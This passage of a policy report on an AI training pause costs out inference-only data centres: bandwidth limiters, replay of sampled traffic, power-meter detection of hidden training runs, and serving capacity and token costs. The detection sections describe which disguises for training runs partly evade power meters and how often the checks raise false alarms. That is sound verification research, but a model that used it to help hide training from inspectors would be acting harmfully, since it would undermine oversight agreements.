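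The largest models are harder to serve on older hardware. An H100 server has eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory, so R1 does not fit on one even at one byte per weight. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests dividing a site into pods with just enough equipment to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. For a model the size of Claude Fable, which the company estimates at 6 trillion weights, the pod is a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. At one byte per weight, the model would take up less than half of that memory and leave the rest for caches. On H100s, the weights alone would fill 75 chips, which would require ten servers (own calculation). The regulator could let small groups of older servers keep their fast links to one another. Otherwise, an older training site may have to serve only mid-sized models.

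No one has published a measurement of how much output a converted site loses. The loss could be close to zero for a model that fits easily in one rack, but 10% or 20% seems possible where a provider had built its whole system around splitting work between racks.

The speed limit costs less if it is designed carefully. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a limiter needs only metadata about the traffic, so it doesn't have to read customers' prompts. They also report that Amodo Design has prototyped a limiter for individual server trays, using network cards with their own processors. They estimate that, for R1, a limit of 10 megabytes a second leaves a group of 72 chips seven times the bandwidth it needs. At that speed, sending out a single set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours (own calculation).

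The same limit would be far too tight if it applied to answers in the form customers receive. Chat services usually stream each token in about 200 bytes of packaging (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). For the same 72 chips, that comes to 144 megabytes a second, so the site would have to add the packaging after the limiter. Video is harder to fit within the limit, because a rack could send only 16 streams at once if each used 5 megabits (0.6 megabytes) a second (own calculation). Providers of video generation, or of agents that watch a screen, would need separate racks with looser limits and closer checks.

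### Recording traffic and replaying a sample

Replay means rerunning some of a site's work to check whether the declared model produces the recorded answers. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed sits on every line between the data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of each passing message and sends the hash to the inspectors, while the provider keeps the message itself. The provider can monitor the line to the inspectors through a passive optical splitter to make sure it carries only hashes.

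Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The provider must feed the prompts and answers behind them into a sealed computer, which runs the approved model on the prompts and reports whether it gets the same answers. In Cankaya's overview, customers' data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and the inspectors learn only the result, in a format agreed beforehand.

Random sampling keeps this cheap. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

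1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a site that misreports one record in a thousand. Cankaya and colleagues note that this chance doesn't depend on the site's size. A site that answers 100 million requests a day and sets aside 1% of its computing for replay could replay 100,000 requests a day, even if each replay took ten times as much computing as the original answer. That is enough for a 95% chance of catching misreporting at a rate of 3 in 100,000 (own calculation; the size of the site and the tenfold figure are assumptions).

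Replay requires the software to give exactly the same answer twice, and most serving software doesn't. Chips round their sums slightly differently depending on which other requests are in the batch, and a tiny difference can change a token and then everything after it. Deterministic software fixes the order of the arithmetic, which makes it somewhat slower. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has reported an overhead of 5%, and DeepSeek described its own as minimal. Both companies use such software in training, so the figure for a busy chat service could be different. A provider might avoid some of the slowdown by recording enough about each batch to reconstruct it later.

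Storing the records is affordable. Fireworks AI's 13 trillion tokens a day would produce 2.6 petabytes of records if every token were sent in its own 200-byte package. At an assumed $20 a terabyte, the disks for one day's records would cost $52,000. At an assumed average price of $0.50 per million tokens, the provider would earn $6.5 million a day, so storage would cost 0.8% of revenue in this worst case (own calculation). The share would fall once old records expired and the provider could reuse the disks.

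The loss of privacy may bother customers more. A provider that must produce the original prompts on demand cannot promise to delete them immediately. Banks, law firms and others that pay extra for immediate deletion would have to compete for Plan A's small allowance of inference without stored records.

Faulty memory or bugs in the checking software will also cause accidental mismatches. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. He proposes testing to learn what ordinary errors look like, and a fixed procedure for investigating the rest. A provider would want that procedure to state how much of a site must stop during an investigation.

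### Reading the power supply

Power readings have the advantage that inspectors can use their own instruments and take no computing time from the service. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this method, one at each end of the power cable.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the power supplied to a whole site. During a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange gradients together, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving has no steady rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. The rhythm of real training drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar that tracks a tone as its frequency drifts. In five-minute stretches of simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm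 rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings a second, which an ordinary meter can take.

They also tried eight ways of disguising the training, and only one worked. In its strongest form, it hid up to 73% of the five-minute stretches, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

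A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute stretch means about three false alarms a day at every site. The full-day rule had a rate of 0.1%, or roughly one false alarm every three years (own calculation), so inspectors would do better to act on daily results. The meter responds to a rhythm, so work other than training can also set it off if it has a similar cycle. All the power data came from a model, and the results still need to be tested at a real site with many chips.

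Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a model, served it or stood idle. The model was tiny, with 168 million weights. In earlier studies, software had learned to recognise training from examples, with accuracies of 97% and 98%. Kimpson's software learned only the declared work (prefill, decode and idling) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

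Kimpson then ran the detector continuously over a separate day of recordings. The detector raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the serving, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle.

One false alarm per 8.8 hours is an excellent result for one chip, but at that rate 220,000 chips would produce 25,000 false alarms an hour (own calculation). No inspection team could investigate that many, so the site would need an automatic response, such as replaying whatever the chip had just been doing. The true rate for a busy chip is also very uncertain, because only about half an hour of the test was decode. Kimpson's upper bound for decode is 6.3 false alarms an hour.

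The method also makes it harder for a provider to change what it runs. The detector flagged all prefill when Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings it learned from. When it learned from only a few minutes of recordings from one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A provider that introduces a new model, or possibly just faster serving software, might need to make new recordings over several days with inspectors present. Kimpson did not test how this burden grows when a site serves many models.

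Power metering and replay work better together. Kimpson cites a companion paper from October, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, on how much undeclared computing a site could do at a given power reading. The limit on that amount is much tighter when inspectors can rerun the declared work. The same power draw can correspond to different amounts of computing, so a meter alone leaves a wide margin, but replay shows how much power the declared work should have drawn. For a first conversion, a meter at the site's supply combined with replay looks more practical than a probe on every chip.

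None of these checks is certain to stop a determined government, which is why their designers recommend using several together.

### Returning to full service and securing some sites further

A site is ready for full service when the sealed computer has reproduced a sample of the site's answers and the power meter has recorded several days of normal work as a baseline. From then on, the site provides what this report calls inference-only service.

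Some sites may also need protection against theft. During a pause, no rival could legally train an equal to the best existing models, so their weights would be even more valuable to a thief. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design meant to resist the most capable states. It divides the site into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND considers the technology proven enough to build such sites today, but they are new buildings designed for the purpose. They would also have limited connections, fixed software and restricted staff access. Fixed software would rule out many of the efficiency gains that make serving cheaper over time. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and they would be a poor fit for a consumer chat service.

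### Adding up the cost

The equipment itself looks cheap. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Plan A, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and checks would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. These figures are consistent, since 20.2 million chips at $40,000 each would be worth about $800 billion, and $1 billion to $9 billion is 0.1% to 1.1% of that (own calculation, at a price that is too high for many of the chips). In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules, including registration and inspections, would raise chip prices by "a few percent", though he says he doesn't know. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. According to Cankaya and colleagues, developing a demonstration gateway would cost a few months' pay for a small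 team of engineers.

Lost output could cost much more than equipment. The table adds up the overheads for a site that has already converted. The low case assumes newer racks and improved wiping, and the high case assumes an older site with weekly 24-hour wipes.

| Overhead | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fast network between racks | 0% | 10% | 25% | Guess |
| Deterministic software | 1% | 5% | 10% | Middle figure reported by one company, for training; others guessed |
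| Computing set aside for replay | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | Guess, guided by the sampling formula |
| Memory wiping | 0.4% | 3.3% | 14.3% | Durations from a first test; frequencies guessed |
| Pauses after false alarms | 0% | 0.9% | 1.9% | Alarm rate measured on one chip; pauses of 5 and 10 minutes guessed |
| **Output that remains** | **98%** | **81%** | **54%** | Own calculation |
| Equipment and stored records | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | Plan A's estimates and Cankaya's upper target, plus storage |
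| **Rise in cost per token** | **2%** | **26%** | **104%** | Own calculation |

In the middle case, multiplying the shares of output left after each overhead gives 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.967 × 0.991 = 0.81 of the original output. The same annual bill is then spread over fewer tokens, so the cost per token rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.81, or 23%. Including the cost of the equipment and records brings the rise to 26%. The calculation ignores any power the site saves while racks are idle. It also treats the overheads as independent, although a provider could probably reduce the first two together by rewriting its software once.

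Only the table's figures for deterministic software (5%), a wipe (24 hours) and the alarm rate come from measurements, and none of those were made at a working inference site. The middle case is best read as a planning allowance of about a quarter, though the true figure could plausibly be a few per cent. New chips designed to be unable to train would avoid some of these overheads.

The most useful figure to measure is the loss from removing the fast network, which is the largest item in the middle column and a pure guess. The figure for wiping comes next, because it depends on a choice the inspectors can make. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calls for demonstrations and pilots that begin with an inference-only retrofit. A provider could do the simplest part of that now by serving an open model such as R1 from the same racks before and after unplugging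 the cables between them, and comparing the amount of output.

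## Estimating how much serving capacity a pause frees

A company that stops training has chips to spare, and a planner needs to know how much more it could serve with them. Let s be the share of the company's computing that went to research and training before the pause, and c the fraction of that share it can turn over to customers. The pause then multiplies its serving capacity by:

M = 1 + c × s ÷ (1 − s)

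Suppose a company has 100 identical chips, with 60 used for research and training and 40 for serving customers, so s is 0.6. If 80% of the 60 are usable for serving (c = 0.8), the company gains 48 chips for serving. It then serves customers with 88 chips instead of 40, or 2.2 times as many.

The formula is very sensitive to s. With c at 0.8, the multiplier is 1.5 when s is 0.4 and 4.2 when s is 0.8 (own calculation). How s is measured also matters. Epoch AI points out that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, so a count of arithmetic operations would understate the research share. Chip time is the right measure because the pause frees chips, and spending is usually the closest public substitute.

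### How companies divide their computing

OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That makes s about 0.5, and if c is 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.8.

Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic come from December 2025 press reports. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and to earn revenue of $4.5 billion at a gross margin of 40%, which implies about $2.7 billion for serving. Training's share of the combined spending, s, was therefore 4.1 ÷ 6.8, or 0.6, and the multiplier is 2.2, as in the worked example.

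The 2026 figures are larger but less informative. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its revenue was 1.72 times that, according to Sacra, a research firm. Sacra warns that this spending covers more than serving customers. Assuming a gross margin still gives an estimate of s. At a margin of 40%, serving would have cost slightly more than the computing bill, so the margin has presumably risen. A margin of 60% implies that s was 0.31, and a margin of 80% implies 0.66. With c at 0.8, the multiplier could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.5 (own calculation, treating all the costs of serving as computing). A regulator with access to the accounts could quickly determine s.

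There is a theoretical reason to expect s to be about a half. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies the trade-off between training and inference to all of a company's computing. Suppose a company uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and ten times more training would cut the inference needed by a factor of ten. It could then use 10 units for each and get the same result with 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if α powers of ten of inference can replace β powers of ten of training, total computing is lowest when training's share is α ÷ (α + β). Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training tenfold takes about 10¹·⁴ times as much inference, which gives a training share of 1.4 ÷ 2.4, or 58% (own calculation).

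That is close to the observed figures, but the match is partly coincidence. The argument concerns the training of models that customers then use, and Epoch AI found that these final runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes on experiments. The capacity a pause frees therefore depends on which research its rules stop. If final runs took a fifth of OpenAI's research computing (an assumption), a pause on those runs alone would raise its serving capacity by 16%, compared with 80% for a pause on all research (own calculation, with c at 0.8).

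### How much of the research is already inference

Some chips in the research share run inference all day on finished or partly trained models, as researchers use coding agents, test models and generate training data.

Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training. The model first generates many answers, and the chips then update its weights according to how good the answers were. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But generation leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time. If each chip performs a fifth as many operations per second during generation as during training, generation takes 63% of the chip time (own calculation; the fifth is an assumption).

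Staff use is growing too. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company could serve billions of dollars more revenue if employees stopped using its models, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue more than tripled from $9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as You and Bye report in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If "billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion a year, staff were using at most 7% to 19% as much computing as paying customers (own calculation). At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, staff use would grow from 1% of a company's computing to 64% in six months. Such growth can't continue for long, but any estimate of staff's share of computing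 will quickly go out of date.

Neither company's public figures give the total. A quarter to a half of research computing seems a reasonable guess, but a planner should ask for the real number. Unlike the rest of the research chips, these already run serving software, so a company could switch them to serving customers in days. It could also keep them for research, because a rule against training does not by itself stop it from running research agents on an approved model, and it may value that work more than extra subscribers.

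### What keeps research chips from serving customers

Research that the rules permit is probably the largest deduction. Under the 80/20 budget that Rodriguez and Cox describe, OpenAI could keep 20% of its computing for research, so at most 30 of the 50 percentage points would move to serving customers. That limits c to 0.6 and the multiplier to 1.6 (own calculation).

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's arithmetic speed with an H100's and ignore its memory. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s has about 186 gigabytes of fast memory per chip and a rack of GB300s has 288, compared with 80 for an H100. SemiAnalysis describes how key-value caches from long conversations fill this memory, so providers have to move part of the cache to slower storage. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) proposes an index that accounts for memory and the links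 between chips.

On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026). Agent-serving capacity per unit of arithmetic capacity therefore grew 1.8-fold. If a company's research chips resembled the world's fleet of a year earlier and its serving chips resembled today's, each H100-equivalent it converted would do only 57% as much serving as one already used for serving (own calculation). If the company had instead kept its newest racks for training, the chips it converted would serve better than its existing serving chips, and c could exceed 1.

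Anthropic uses a mix of Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power at the end of 2025. Serving software written for one type of chip needs work before it runs well on another, which would lower c in the first months and matter less later.

Contracts could matter more than engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, some under contracts they can end early. A company that can't find enough customers for its former training chips may hand them back. Its c then falls, but the chips' owner can offer them to somebody else. Power contracts are also a problem for sites that agreed to cut their consumption when the local grid is short. Such a site can pause a training run and resume it later, but a chat service would have to turn customers away,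 probably at a busy time of day.

The location of the chips looks like a less serious obstacle. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A signal takes roughly 50 milliseconds to cross 10,000 kilometres of optical fibre, which a user waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice. Laws that require data to stay in the customer's country are a harder obstacle than distance.

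Losing the fast network between racks can also lower output, but this would happen at every monitored site, including those that already served customers. The output lost to the checks should therefore reduce the whole total, not only c. In the middle case, a converted site kept 81% of its output.

| Case | s | c | Multiplier | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Anthropic in late 2026, assuming a 60% margin | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
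| Middle: OpenAI in 2025 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.3 |
| High: Anthropic in 2025 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The values of c are all guesses. The middle one assumes that the rules permit a fifth of the research to continue, that poorer memory and unfamiliar chips reduce what is left by 15%, and that contracts and location remove 5% of the remainder (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.65). In the low case, the checks use up the entire gain. During transitional inference, before engineers have fitted most of the equipment, capacity should be closer to the figures in the fourth column.

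These multipliers apply to leading AI companies and their customers, and the effect on the world's serving capacity is much smaller. The five developers that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the sum of its median estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so the five had a little over a third. If all of them split their computing as OpenAI did, and all other chips were already serving, the middle value of c would raise world serving capacity by 14% (own calculation). Other companies train models too, so the increase would probably be somewhat larger. A business that rents chips to run an open model should expect much less relief than a Claude or ChatGPT subscriber.

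### What the multiplier means in tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a rack can produce, using Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. A GB200 rack can do arithmetic for one group of requests while it reads memory for another, so the slower of the two jobs sets the pace. For B simultaneous requests, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

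arithmetic = 1.5 × B
memory reading = 869 + 0.5 × B

The fixed 869 is the time the rack spends reading the model's weights, once for each of the 1,000 tokens. Adding requests spreads that time over more users until B reaches about 869. Beyond that point, arithmetic speed is the limit, and a larger batch doesn't increase throughput. Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI included a common speed-up, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, and then fitted its throughput model to 111 measured runs. It estimated 400,000 output tokens a second for each GB200 rack.

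OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the middle case, a pause would have moved 566,000 of them to serving. If that capacity were all GB200s running a model like Kimi K2.6, it would produce about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or 107,000 a day for each of OpenAI's billion or so users (own calculation, assuming no idle chips and no output lost to checks).

That would be plenty for chat, but the figure falls steeply as prompts get longer. Epoch AI estimated that all the world's Blackwell chips, the family that includes GB200s and GB300s, could together serve 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, which are typical of agents working on large software projects. At that length, the same freed chips would give each user about 2,700 tokens a day. A shift from chat to agents can therefore use up far more capacity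 than a pause adds.

### How long the chips keep working

There is little public evidence on how often AI chips fail in service, so the contracts buyers sign are a better guide for now to how long they last. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two clusters of data centres until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. One of the clusters is presumably Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents by September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If so, its oldest chips would be four years and eight months old when the agreement ends. The agreement allows early cancellation, so it shows only that the companies expect the chips to last that long.

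Rents also help show whether older chips are still worth running. A one-year rental of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1,275 watts. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, with 30% extra for cooling, the power costs 13 cents an hour (own calculation). The rent could therefore fall by more than 90% from $2 and still cover the electricity. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so chips available at short notice still cost extra.

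Owners normally retire a working chip because a newer one makes better use of the same power and floor space. A pause that also held back new chips would remove most of the reason to do this, and owners would run their chips until they broke. They would still need spare memory, cables and cooling parts, so a ban on making AI chips should still allow factories to make these parts.

The fleet would also be young. If the world's stock of computing grew 2.6-fold in a year, 62% of it was less than a year old at the end (own calculation). Losses might therefore be well under 10% a year at first, then rise as most of the fleet aged together.

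### Two ways to lose the gain

Wear alone would erode the freed capacity slowly. If the fleet shrinks by 10% a year and the company replaces nothing, capacity in the middle case, before checks, starts at 1.65 times its old level and returns to that level after 4.8 years. After accounting for checks, it takes 2.8 years. In the high case, before checks, it takes 7.5 years (own calculation).

Growing demand is a fast one. If customers want twice as many tokens each year and the fleet stays the same size, the middle case lasts just under nine months and the high case just under fourteen. Both things could happen together, and better serving software could offset some of the loss. If demand grows by a factor g each year, the fleet loses a fraction w and software raises output per chip by a fraction e, then the number of years until the gain is gone is:

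t = ln M ÷ ln( g ÷ ((1 − w) × (1 + e)) )

If M is 1.65, demand doubles each year, 10% of chips wear out each year and software doesn't improve, the gain lasts seven and a half months. If work on efficient serving is allowed to continue and raises output per chip by 50% a year, the gain lasts about twice as long, 15 months (own calculation; the 50% is an assumption).

Doubling seems a fair planning assumption for the first year or two, with a wide margin on both sides, though recent growth has been faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processed had grown about tenfold in a year, as had one estimate of the total for all providers. At that rate, the capacity freed in the middle case would last less than three months. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. But much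 of this growth came from better models, which could do work that earlier ones couldn't. A pause would end that source of growth, though people would keep finding uses for the models they had.

Existing unmet demand may also use up some of the freed capacity immediately. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet full demand, despite record investment. Chips freed by a pause would first go to customers whom providers had been limiting or turning away.

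### The chips that would have come anyway

The total computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023 (Juniewicz and You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

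The pause frees about as many chips as a few months of growth would add. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If capacity kept pace with spending, Anthropic would reach 1.65 times its present capacity in about four months without any pause, and OpenAI in about five and a half. For the world as a whole, the 14% gain equals one to two months of growth. In the middle case, the five developers would together free about 2 million H100-equivalents, based on their fleets at the end of 2025. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped that much in one quarter of 2026 (own calculations).

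Chip production therefore matters more than the conversion. The table sets serving capacity just before the pause at 1 and compares three paths with demand that doubles every year. The middle path assumes that factories sell as much computing each year as they did in the year to mid-2026. Both pause columns include 10% wear and leave out checks and software progress.

| Years from the start | Demand | Pause, no new chips | Pause, flat chip sales | No pause |
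|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 17.6 |

(Own calculation. The last column extends the 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic capacity, ignores retired chips and assumes that companies go on giving the same share to research.)

Without new chips, a pause leaves customers better off than they would be without one for only about six months. If chip sales stay flat, the advantage lasts nearly a year, and supply keeps up with doubling demand for about a year and a half. The no-pause column may be too low for agents, whose capacity grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, or too high if shortages of power or memory limit chip supply.

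Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing capacity produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Most of that capacity would be lost if the pause also closed the chip factories. Keeping them open would leave many more chips available for training if the agreement collapsed, which worries Kokotajlo. Chips that can serve models but not train them would add capacity with less of that risk.

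## Calculating the cost of a token on existing chips

Calculating the cost of a token requires three numbers: what a chip costs per hour, how many tokens it can produce in an hour, and the share of those tokens that the provider sells (utilisation).

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 10⁶ ÷ (tokens per hour × utilisation)

If a chip costs $2 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour, and its operator sells half of them, each million sold costs 40 cents. The inputs are hard to estimate. The hourly cost depends on whether it includes buying the chip, and the tokens per hour depend heavily on how fast each user wants an answer.

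The worked example below uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, running on Nvidia's GB300 rack of 72 chips.

### What a chip costs per hour

*Full cost* includes the purchase of chips, servers and buildings, spread over their working life. Nvidia describes its slightly older GB200 rack as a $5 million investment, or about $69,400 per chip. To recover that sum with interest at a rate r over n years, an owner needs this much from every hour:

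hourly capital cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ 8,760

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the economics of data centres, put the cost of capital for big technology companies at about 6% after inflation. At that rate and an assumed life of five years, the build-up for one chip is:

- **Capital:** $1.88 an hour.
- **Power:** 17 cents. A GB300 draws 2.12 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, and the assumed price is 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.
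- **Staff, repairs and spare parts:** 15 cents. This is a guess, equal to about $62 million a year for a 100-megawatt site with 47,000 chips.

The total is $2.20 (own calculation). This estimate is crude because it includes the building in the $5 million and assumes it lasts only as long as the chips. It is still close to the $2.31 that SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives for a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) that buys in volume. The rest of this section uses $2.31 because it comes from a detailed cost model.

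Depreciation, the loss of a chip's value over its life, is the largest and most disputed part of the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years. Some cloud companies use six years in their accounts, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that financial analysts criticised them for this until rents for old chips began to rise. In the build-up above, the full cost is $2.61 an hour with a four-year life and $1.93 with a six-year life. The interest rate matters about as much. If lenders charged 12% because they feared a sudden end to the pause, a chip with a five-year life would cost $2.52 an hour (own calculation).

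*Cash cost* includes only power, staff and upkeep, and leaves out the purchase price. For a GB300 it is 32 cents an hour, about a seventh of the full cost.

### How many tokens it produces

SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a benchmark from May 2026, used requests with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,024. In one run, 28 of the rack's chips handled prefill and another 32 handled decode, with up to 3,072 requests in progress. Each user received about 26 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Each chip processed 6,812 tokens a second, counting prompts and answers, or 24.5 million an hour.

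At $2.31 an hour and full utilisation, a million tokens cost 9.4 cents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 70% utilisation, which raises the cost to 13.5 cents. But eight-ninths of those tokens are input tokens, which cost less to process than output tokens. Because separate chips processed the input and generated the output, each cost can be calculated separately. A million input tokens cost 7 cents and a million output tokens cost 65 cents, about nine times as much (own calculation).

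Three things determine how many tokens a chip produces in an hour:

**Batch size.** A larger batch produces more tokens each time the chip reads the weights, but the batch's caches have to fit in memory. The GB300 rack has the same memory bandwidth as the GB200 and 50% more memory. In the May benchmark, at 27 tokens a second per user, it produced 2.8 times as many tokens per chip as the GB200, mainly because it could fit larger batches.

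Larger batches lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer. When SemiAnalysis raised the speed from 16 to 36 tokens a second per user, output fell from 10,608 tokens a second per chip to 2,036. A provider that promises quick answers can therefore pay about five times as much per token as one that doesn't, with the same model and chips.

**Context length.** Longer prompts take more arithmetic and fill more memory. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6 gains nothing from batches larger than 869 with 8,000-token prompts, or larger than 130 with 25,000-token prompts. Agents offset some of this by reusing their caches. When SemiAnalysis replayed real coding sessions, with most of each prompt already cached, a GB300 processed a million tokens for 2.1 cents at 111 tokens a second per user. At the same speed, a million tokens cost 10.7 cents with fresh 8,000-token prompts.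 A coding session uses so many tokens that it can still cost far more than a chat.

Software updates change all these figures quickly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* covers the August version of the same model. At 64 tokens a second per user, a speed that was extremely expensive with the May software, the GB300 cost 6.5 cents per million tokens at full utilisation and the GB200 cost 5.7 cents, so the newer rack no longer had an advantage. The GB300's cost still rose to 66.5 cents at 157 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives a cost of $2.10 per million tokens at 200 tokens a second.

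If the August figure is right, the worked example's cost should be about 30% lower, for a service more than twice as fast. The example still uses the May run because that run's chip counts are public. The later pages include a warning that, for setups with separate prefill and decode chips, their figures may be divided by the number of chips in only one of the two groups, which would make the cost look too low.

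The benchmark also suggests that the capacity estimates in the previous section may be too high. A full GB300 rack working at the May rate would produce about 54,500 output tokens a second, roughly a seventh of the 400,000 that Epoch AI estimated for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than Kimi K2.6, and the May run did not use a small model to draft tokens, a technique that Epoch AI thinks raises output 1.6 to 2 times. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. At the measured rate, the chips freed at OpenAI would give each user about 15,000 tokens a day rather than 107,000 (own calculation).

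### What chips rent and resell for

A provider that bought its chips before the pause, or buys them second-hand after it, needs to know their market value, but resale prices are hard to find. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* looked at the first resale and rental deals for the B300, a close relative of the GB300, in May 2026. Prices varied widely, and buyers had no public price to compare them with.

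Rental prices are easier to find, though the sources disagree. For the GB300, SemiAnalysis gives a retail rate of $5.00 an hour, while the cheapest offer in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was $4.31 in September. The same list showed the older GB200 at $6.22. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 in late November and the H100 at $2.95. Advertised prices tend to be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 in transactions, but their median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

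All these rents are well above the cost of owning the chips because chips are in short supply. A chip's resale value is roughly what a buyer expects to earn from it after cash costs, discounted to the present. A GB300 with four years left, earning $5.00 an hour throughout, would be worth $142,000, twice its purchase price (own calculation). A buyer would pay that much only if they expected the shortage to last.

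A pause would remove the customers who rent chips for training. There is no direct evidence of how far rents would then fall, but there have been two recent periods of weaker demand:

- One-year H100 contracts cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and only $1.70 in October 2025, a fall of 43%, before recovering to $2.35 by March 2026.
- The B200, the standard version of the Blackwell chip, rented for $2.31 in early March 2026, then $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz.

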